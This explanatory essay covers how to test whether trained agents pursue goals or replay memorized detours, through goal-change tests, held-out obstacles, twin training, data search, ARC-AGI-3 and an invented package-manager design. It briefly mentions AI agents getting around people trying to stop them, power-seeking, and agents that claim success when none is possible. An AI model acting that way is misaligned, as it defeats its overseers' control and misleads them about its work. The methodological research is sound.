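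*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* reports an experiment in which simulated agents learned to leave a maze through the left exit before their goal was switched to the right exit. After the switch, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of practice on the left exit changed their behaviour significantly from the first trials. Agents with more practice, up to 320,000 steps, behaved more habitually. The same network design can therefore pass or fail a goal-change test depending on how long it has practised one goal.

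Training on many goals creates a different problem, because the agent may memorize what to do for each one. In the small grid with one wall, a table needs 210 entries if the goal is always in the same corner, and 16 × 210 = 3,360 if it can be on any of the 16 squares. An agent with the larger table goes around any single wall to a goal on any square and changes course as soon as someone moves the goal, so it passes the combined test without calculating anything.

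Many agents have trained on a wide range of goals. The taxi networks learned from rides to destinations all over Manhattan, and developers train coding agents on thousands of different tasks. A goal chosen for the test may therefore have appeared in training, just as an obstacle may have. The experimenter has to keep both the new goal and the block out of training. If the goal was never on a particular square during training, the table has no entries for a goal there.

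Making both changes in the same trial also helps, because a goal change alone would have made the successor-representation agents in the small maze look like planners.

### What counts as having a goal

People disagree about how much it matters whether a detour came from memory because they use the word "goal" for different purposes. Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* ties goals to prediction in new circumstances. On this view, a detour learned in training is compatible with having a goal but is poor evidence for one.

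*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) assumes that an agent learns one goal from the "training-compatible goal set", the set of goals consistent with its training rewards. A detour that served several of these goals in training, as the mouse's routes to the cheese in the corner did, can't show which one the agent has.

On a more permissive view, which comes up in discussions of AI risk, an agent wants something, in a behaviourist sense, if it keeps steering back toward it whatever gets in the way. How the agent does this doesn't matter. Wanting is a matter of degree, and what the agent wants need not be what its developers intended. An agent with a large store of detours counts as more goal-directed because it can get past more obstacles.

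The view that choosing among learned alternatives is still goal-directed makes practical sense, because when an agent gets around someone trying to stop it, it makes little difference at the time whether the agent remembered how. But the source of the detour matters for predicting the next attempt, because an agent that relies on a store of memorized detours will fail at some obstacle the store doesn't cover. People who hold this view mostly have in mind long projects in a world full of surprises, where no store could cover everything. They and their opponents would largely agree about agents that succeed at such projects, but disagree about agents that have only passed a few familiar tests.

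Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that treats an agent as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimizing for some end. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour doesn't show whether it wants cheese.

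It can also be unclear how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, something yellow, or simply not to be hungry. Moving the goal resolves part of this uncertainty. If the experimenter puts the cheese in one place and a yellow block in another, the mouse's choice helps distinguish wanting cheese from wanting something yellow. There will always be more specific descriptions that nobody has tested, so the result supports a claim like "it follows the cheese rather than the colour" better than "it wants cheese".

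Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical about looking for goals inside a network, since different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a serious reason to doubt that goals can be read from raw weights, but it applies less to studies of a network's activity while it works, such as the one that found the taxi network's goal compass.

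Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how agents behave in realistic simulations, where researchers can see whether the agents persist under different constraints. They accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions behind them. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out the goal-change test, but it counts against concluding from a pass that there is a goal inside the agent.

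### People learn their detours too

Most human detours are learned, and nobody concludes from this that people have no goals. Akam and colleagues give the example of someone who has commuted for years and no longer plans the trip. The commuter chooses among a few learned responses, such as taking one road at rush hour and another at other times. If the usual road is closed, the commuter may take a familiar alternative without thinking.

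We are still confident that the commuter is trying to get to work, because we know a lot about how people behave when their goals change. The commuter would stay home on a public holiday and would soon learn a new route if the office moved. Laboratory evidence also suggests that practice doesn't easily make people's actions independent of their goals. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments designed to make people act out of habit through repetition, none of which succeeded.

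The comparison with people is therefore a good reason not to treat a learned detour as evidence against a goal, but it doesn't justify assuming that a trained agent has a goal. An experimenter who has seen an agent get around a block does not yet know what it would do if the goal moved, and has no lifetime of experience with similar agents to predict this from.

Animal researchers face much the same difficulty. According to *The irreconcilability of insight*, the pigeon experiment raised a lasting worry that observers may be unable to tell insight from simpler learning, although the paper argues that some animal cases are insight. Epstein and colleagues suspected that chimpanzees and children who solve such problems have usually had experiences like those given to the pigeons. Epstein's team could show which experiences mattered because they had trained different pigeons differently. Köhler's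 observations could not show this, because little was known about what his chimpanzees had already done with boxes.

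## Building perturbations that training did not contain

To test a trained agent as cleanly as Epstein's team tested its pigeons, experimenters need an obstacle that they can show was not in the agent's training. But "not in the agent's training" can mean several things, and the meaning that is easiest to prove is the least informative.

### Three grades of absence

Take the coding agent that created a virtual environment after pip refused to install a package. An experimenter who thinks the agent did not get this fix from its training could be making any of three claims:

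- *No exact copy:* training never contained this error message, for this package, followed by this command.
- *No near copy:* training never contained the same fix with small differences, such as another package name or a reworded message.
- *No solution of the same kind:* training never contained a fix that works for the same reason, which here is that the package goes into a separate place where the agent may install what it likes.

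The first claim might be true if the package is brand new, but the other two are almost certainly false. Showing that training contained no near copies rules out a memorized detour, but the agent could still have applied a learned rule. Only the absence of solutions of the same kind from training counts against that.

Research on copied code makes similar distinctions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classification of four types: code that is identical apart from layout and comments, code that is identical apart from names, code that is alike except for some changed statements, and code written differently to do the same job. The second and third types are near copies, and the fourth is a solution of the same kind.

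The strength of the third claim depends on how broadly the experimenter describes the solution. "Create a virtual environment" is narrow. "Put the package somewhere you have permission to write" covers many more fixes. "If one way fails, try another" covers nearly everything, and every coding agent has trained on it. The experimenter therefore has to write down the kind of solution before the test, precisely enough for someone else to check it against the training data.

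### Why new draws from the generator make poor tests

The obvious way to get a new obstacle is to run the training generator again. If the developers kept a log of training perturbations, a simple formula estimates how often this will work. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea:

chance that the next perturbation is new ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of perturbations in the log, and N₁ is the number that appear in it exactly once. This works because a perturbation removed at random from the log can be treated as the next draw. It is new compared with the rest of the log only if it appeared exactly once, which is true for a share N₁/n of the perturbations.

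If 400 perturbations appear only once in a log of a million, the probability that the next draw is new is about 0.04 percent. A test with 1,000 more draws would therefore contain, on average, less than one new perturbation.

In a large environment, the estimate can be close to 100 percent. Of 10,000 random loop-free mazes with 5 by 5 cells, nearly all appear only once, so the next maze is almost certainly new. But if the experimenter counts junctions instead of mazes, each of the 15 patterns appears thousands of times rather than once, so the estimate is zero. Both estimates are correct, the first for whole mazes and the second for junctions.

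The estimate therefore depends on a rule for when two perturbations count as the same. For continuous quantities such as friction, no two values are exactly equal, so the experimenter has to sort them into bins first. The formula also assumes that the next perturbation comes from the same distribution as those in the log, which isn't true if the trainer widened the ranges during training, as OpenAI did for the robot hand.

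A better test uses perturbations that the training generator could not have produced. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) trained agents on six simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They drew the physical parameters from one range for training, then tested the agents both inside that range and on more extreme values on either side. Agents trained with ordinary methods handled new values inside the range fairly well but had more difficulty with the extreme values, which training could not have contained. The distance from the training range also matters, because a pole slightly longer than any in training is nearly a copy of one the agent has already balanced.

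### Training a twin that had the practice

The most reliable way to know an agent's training history is to train the agent. The experimenter excludes one class of perturbation from training and logs everything that happens. A second agent, the twin, gets the same network and the same amount of training, but its training includes the excluded perturbations.

An agent can fail at a new obstacle because the obstacle is new or because it is hard, and the twin is needed to distinguish the two. Suppose a team wants to know whether a policy for a four-legged robot can find a way to walk with a locked knee. The numbers in this table are invented and give the share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal.

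| Controller (invented results) | Healthy robot | One knee locked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that never trained with a locked knee | 96% | 60% |
| Twin that trained with locked knees | 96% | 80% |
| Recording of the normal gait, played back | 90% | 10% |

The unpractised policy loses 36 percentage points when the knee locks. The twin loses 16 even with practice, so at least that much of the loss plausibly comes from difficulty, since a robot with a locked knee is a worse robot. The other 20 points are the cost of novelty. The recording shows what happens without any adjustment, and makes it possible to say how much of the benefit of practice the first policy managed without:

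(60 − 10) / (80 − 10) ≈ 0.71

The unpractised policy's 60 percent would be an excellent result if the twin had reached only 62 percent, but a mediocre one if the twin had reached 96.

A twin can also do badly because it trained poorly, so its score is only a lower limit on what is possible. This happened with the Amidar agent trained on boards without enemies. With 100 trials for each policy, chance gives the 20-point difference a standard error of about 6 points. Two networks trained in the same way can differ by more than that, so the team should train several copies of each.

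Excluding a locked knee from training also means excluding very weak motors and narrow joint limits, which have a similar effect. A knee can also stop moving by accident, for example when a simulated robot wedges its foot under a step. The team should therefore log every command and joint angle as well as the simulator's settings. It can then search for moments when a knee received a command and did not move, drop those episodes and train again.

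If an agent learned everything in a simulator, researchers can use such a log to prove that training contained no exact copy of a perturbation and to measure how close the nearest match was. It is harder to rule out that the agent practiced a similar solution. For example, a healthy robot that stumbles has to balance on three legs for a moment, and that may be most of the skill it needs when a leg is damaged.

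Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind with language models in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They also trained copies of the models with 500 of those examples replaced by reworked versions of 125 puzzles from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They then tested all the models on 125 other MuSR puzzles that they had kept out of this training. The copies trained on the reworked puzzles scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than those trained only on ordinary examples. For one of the models, part of this difference arose because the copy trained only on ordinary examples got worse as training went on.

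This stage of training included neither the test puzzles nor reworked versions of them. The benefit came from other puzzles of the same kind, so an experimenter who checked only for copies of the test items would have missed the source.

Both copies start from the same pretrained model, so the comparison isolates only what the last stage of training added. To control the whole history, researchers have to pretrain both copies too, which is now feasible for small models. *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), announced five fully open models in November 2026, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 also released the training code and intermediate checkpoints so that researchers with modest hardware can study how models learn. Models this small may be too weak for difficult software work. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a research agent with 4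 billion parameters that was trained entirely in simulated search environments. Researchers can own and change these environments, which makes it easy to exclude a class of obstacle from the agent's training there, but not from the text its language model was trained on earlier.

Biologists need a similar control when they study how a body copes with something new. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, kept flatworms in barium chloride, which blocks the potassium channels in cell membranes. Most of the worms lost their heads and then grew new ones that tolerated barium. In 12 of these worms, 132 genes out of nearly 40,000 differed in activity from those of intact worms. Growing any new head changes gene activity, so the researchers also examined worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain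 water. Only 42 of the 132 genes had also changed in those worms, so most of the response was specific to barium. Ten of the 12 barium-treated worms shared one pattern of activity and two may have had another, which suggests that there are few solutions and that worms reliably arrive at them. But the worms may have inherited a response to similar chemicals, and nobody has a record of what their ancestors encountered, so the result doesn't show that each worm works out its solution afresh.

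### Searching the training data

An experimenter who did not train the model can still search its training data if the developers have published it, but this is a large task. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the main pretraining set for the Olmo 3 models contains 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

A search engine called infini-gram makes exact searches of such data fast. It stores the position of every token in a list, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The engine finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to compare a model's answer with everything the model trained on. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, and takes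 about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

If an experimenter gives a tool a made-up name and a search of the training data finds no match, the data contain no exact copy of any instruction for using the tool under that name. But the search can miss instructions that are worded differently. Gurioli and colleagues replaced some of the names in code fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces and tested whether OLMoTrace could find where each fragment had come from. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the correct source, so first place counts 1 and second place a half. For fragments of 60 tokens, OLMoTrace averaged 0.44, while a method they designed to tolerate renaming averaged 0.90. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that also occur in many other files.

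Their own method looks only for exact and renamed copies. They note that code that does the same job differently may have no single source to find. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such cases in the data for Olmo 3. They used one model to find passages with a similar meaning and another to judge whether learning one task would be enough to solve the other. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76 percent of the competition problems in a second benchmark. Most of these matches would have passed the filters that developers use to keep test problems out of training. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the matches from one benchmark and almost none from the other.

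The search also covered only a random 1 percent of the pretraining data, though it covered all the later training data. A fix that appears ten times in the full pretraining set has about a 10 percent chance of turning up in the sample, and one that appears a hundred times has only a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Although a match proves that training contained the fix, the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

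A match doesn't prove that the model learned from it, either. The software developer Simon Willison asked an Olmo 3 model about himself and got several false statements. He reported that the documents OLMoTrace highlighted shared phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. To establish a cause, researchers have to retrain the model without the suspected examples, which open data make possible. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's open data and tested targeted fixes.

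None of this helps with models whose developers keep the training data secret, and those include the most capable coding agents. Experimenters have to rely on timing for these models.

### Inventing rules after training has ended

A model can't have trained on an obstacle that didn't exist until its weights were fixed, so an experimenter can use a random number generator to create one after training ends. This method also works for closed models and doesn't require searching the training data.

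For example, the experimenter could write twelve functions for handling files, make up twelve meaningless names, and assign the names to the functions at random. There are

12 × 11 × 10 × … × 1 = 479,001,600

ways to do this, so a model that guessed the whole assignment would be right about once in half a billion attempts. If it uses the functions correctly, it must have learned the names during the test, from the manual or by trying them out.

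But all 479,001,600 arrangements differ only in their names. Once the agent has read that "dral" copies a file and "moop" deletes one, it can use the new words to carry out any fix it knows from ordinary software. The random draw proves only that the names are new, and the solution may still be memorized.

An experimenter can test for this directly by writing the standard workarounds as short programs, translating them into the invented names, and running them. If any of them gets past the obstacle, the familiar solution still works. To make it fail, the experimenter has to invent rules as well as names, for instance that deleting a file also locks the one created before it. Some random rules make the task impossible, and others make it so easy that an agent can pass by typing commands at random. A program that searches all possible sequences of commands can identify both. Even a rule that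 passes these checks may resemble a puzzle in the model's training data, and with a closed model nobody can find out whether it does.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test built from unfamiliar environments is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has a handful of possible actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognizable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so a learned habit of fetching keys would not help.

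*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report, describes a practical check on novelty. For any two games, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This comes close to checking whether the games have the same kind of solution, but it compares them with each other rather than with what a model has trained on.

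The foundation divides the games into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing companies' models through their online interfaces, with a small risk of leaks |
| Fully private | 55 | The foundation's competition |

The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different. The official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games. To show why, the foundation published a program that gets 100 percent on every public game by replaying recorded human moves from a lookup table, like the one that played tic-tac-toe.

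Official tests also exclude outside software written to help with these games, because it can contain the designer's solution. In one variant of a game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent alone and 97.1 percent with tools that researchers had built after studying three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0 percent with and without the tools.

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs the first time it sees each level. The foundation divides the number of actions needed by people who were also new to the game by the player's number, then squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1 percent, for that level. An agent that gets through by trying everything therefore scores very low, while one that completes every level with 12 percent more actions than the human baseline scores about 80 percent.

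When the test came out in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest official score, 0.50 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 percent, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 scored 0.20 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10 percent. For each game, at least two of the ten people who tried it had completed every level.

Agents soon did far better on the public games, which, as *Schema* (2026) notes, are the only ones most academic researchers can use. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), coding agents came close to the maximum score on all 25. The researchers hid the test's name and the games' labels from the agents, but two of the models came out after the games did and could have recognized a game from how it looked or behaved. The paper therefore concludes only that the public set is saturated.

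To score well on the private games, a model has to learn each game's rules quickly while playing. But it may have acquired this ability by training on similar games, which a developer can generate in large numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this may have happened with the previous versions of the test, whose puzzles were grids of numbers standing for colours. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had not named the test or said which colour each number stood for. Keeping games private prevents training on exact copies but not on games of the same kind, and outsiders can't tell how much of that training a closed model has had.

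### New combinations of familiar parts

An obstacle can also be new because it combines familiar parts in a new way, such as two walls on a grid where training had only one. The advantage is that the agent has practised every part, so unfamiliar parts can't explain a failure.

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure this for questions about films. They call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. A network might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

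To compare training with testing, they calculate

C(P, Q) = Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of the training data that item k makes up, qₖ is its share of the test data, and the sum runs over all items. The result is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The *divergence* is 1 − C. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds, and look for a split of the data in which the atoms diverge as little as possible (at most 0.02) and the compounds as much as possible.

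The same formula works for obstacles. A simple example with a coding agent has four of them, which always come in pairs:

- Training, half each: missing package with no network; full disk with read-only folder.
- Test, half each: missing package with full disk; no network with read-only folder.

Each obstacle makes up a quarter of the atoms in training and a quarter in the test, so the atom divergence is 0. No pair occurs in both, so the compound divergence is 1.

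If 1 percent of the training tasks had combined a missing package with a full disk, the sum would be 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.34, and the compound divergence would fall to 0.66. With α = 0.5, it would fall only to 0.93. The small exponent makes the measure more sensitive to whether training contained a combination than to how often it did, which suits an experimenter looking for memorized detours.

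Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on about 96,000 questions each. When the training and test questions were split at random, the networks answered 97 to 99 percent of the test questions correctly. When the split maximized compound divergence, they answered 15 to 19 percent correctly. Accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. These were small networks trained from scratch in 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that accuracy on a random split can greatly overstate how well a network generalizes.

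The method needs a complete list of the combinations in training. This list is easy to get when a program generated the data and recorded its steps, but impossible to get for most text from the internet. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to data that people wrote, and requires every atom (basic part) to appear in training at least once. This requirement ensures only that the parts are familiar. If the model was pretrained, the test combinations may have appeared in its pretraining data.

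Some new combinations of obstacles also need no new solution. If a package is missing and a folder is read-only, the agent may be able to fix one and then the other, as it did in training. A useful test combines obstacles whose usual fixes interfere. For example, the standard workaround for a refused installation is to create a virtual environment, which takes up disk space. If the disk is also full, the workaround fails, and the agent has to notice this and free some space first.

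### Closing the familiar alternative as well

If an experimenter knows which detour an agent has practised, the simplest approach is to block that detour too. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik did this with rats in 1930. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long path to the food. The short and medium paths shared the last stretch before the food, while the long path bypassed that stretch.

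The rats first learned all three paths. They came to prefer the short one, and took the middle one when a block closed the short path before the junction. For the test, the experimenters moved the block to the stretch shared by the short and middle paths. A rat ran down the short path, met the block and had to turn back. If it had learned "when the short path is blocked, take the middle one", it would have gone down the middle path and met the same block again. Most rats took the long path instead.

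Later experimenters disagreed about the explanation. Keller and Hill returned to the experiment in 1936, and Harsh and Kuo in 1937. Similar results appeared again, but small changes to the maze could alter them. Kuo's title, *Forced Movement or Insight?*, raises the possibility that the rats' movements as they came back from the block steered them toward the long path. An experimenter can easily check this in artificial agents by mirroring the maze, moving the starting point or turning the agent around before it chooses.

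The rats already knew the long path, but they now had a new reason to take it, which depended on knowing that the other two paths shared a stretch. Their first choice after the block matters most, because a rat that tries the middle path and then the long one also reaches the food but may only be trying the paths in a fixed order. An agent that chose at random between the two remaining paths would take the long one half the time, and ten such agents would all take it in about one in a thousand experiments (1/1,024).

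Coding agents also have shared stretches like this. Pip normally downloads packages from the same server whether or not it runs inside a virtual environment. If pip reports that it can't reach the server, setting up a virtual environment won't help. An agent that understands this will look for a copy of the package on the disk or for another server. An agent that sets up the virtual environment first is probably following a habit.

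This method works only if the experimenter knows every alternative the agent practised in training. One way to find them is to run the agent many times on easier versions of the task, record each solution it uses, and block those solutions one after another, though this may still miss some. Also, if the experimenter leaves only one solution open, an agent with enough attempts will find it by elimination, so the test needs a limit on the number of attempts.

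### A complete design with an invented package manager

The five methods cover different gaps, and an experimenter can combine them in one test. The following design is for a coding agent that uses a package manager invented for the experiment.

The package manager keeps five packages on six shelves. A script can run only if the packages it needs are on the same shelf. Twelve commands move packages, and each works only under some condition, such as "shelf 4 is empty". A generator randomly chooses each command's name, effects and condition, and writes a manual. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 ways to place the packages, so an ordinary search program can check all of them and find the shortest solution to any task.

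The agent's job is to run a script that draws a chart. The obstacle disables both the usual sequence of commands and a familiar substitute for one of them. The agent can then succeed only by moving a package the script doesn't need, which meets the condition for another command. The experimenter records the kind of solution under test in advance as "move something irrelevant out of the way first".

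1. *Train twins.* Take an open language model with published training data and make several pairs of copies. Train all of them on tasks with hundreds of randomly generated package managers. For one copy in each pair, a search program removes every task that can't be solved without moving an irrelevant package. The other copy gets such tasks as well, within the same total amount of training. Log every command, and look for cases where an agent in the first group cleared a shelf by accident.
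2. *Fix the order of events.* Publish a digital fingerprint of the finished weights. Then generate the test package managers from a number that nobody could have known at the time, such as the result of a later public lottery.
3. *Search the data.* Look for the invented names, and use a search by meaning to find similar puzzles. There will be some, because many well-known puzzles involve clearing a space. The experiment can therefore rule out exact copies for the agent's whole history, but solutions of the same kind only for the training in step 1.
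4. *Check each obstacle.* Confirm with the search program that a solution exists. Translate the standard workarounds into the new commands and confirm that they fail. These include repeating the command, changing the order, copying the files by hand and using an ordinary virtual environment. Discard any task that random commands solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, the limit that the designers of ARC-AGI-3 use for their levels.
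5. *Hold out the combination.* Make sure that the training tasks sometimes disabled the usual command and sometimes its substitute, but never both together.
6. *Run the test.* In a fresh session, let the agent complete a few ordinary tasks so that it settles on its usual sequence. Then introduce the obstacle, and allow at most three times as many commands as the shortest solution needs.

The agent should face several versions of the situation, each with about 200 newly generated package managers. That keeps the standard error of each success rate below 4 percentage points for any one agent.

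| Condition | Suitable response | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing disabled | Use the usual commands | Checks that the agent can work with the package manager |
| Only the usual command disabled | Use the familiar substitute | Measures how well it uses a practised detour |
| Both disabled | Move an irrelevant package first | Tests the detour that was missing from training |
| Both disabled, and the user now wants a plain table | Leave the packages alone | Applies the goal-change test |
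| Both disabled, with no solution left | Report that the script can't run | Catches agents that claim success whatever happens |

Besides whether the agent succeeds, the experimenter records its first command after the refusal and how its number of commands compares with the shortest solution. The experimenter should compare both measures with the twin's. If the twin also fails when both commands are disabled, the task is too hard or the training was too short, and the other agent's failure is only weak evidence that it memorized a detour.

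An experimenter can run the same test on a closed model, but can carry out only steps 2, 4 and 6 in full. The experimenter can be sure that the model has never seen these particular package managers, but can't know what else its training included.

Each package manager can be used for only one round of testing, because later models may train on the transcripts once they are on the internet. The generator can produce new package managers with very little effort, but a developer who obtains it can use it to train agents, so the experimenter should also keep its rules private until testing is over.
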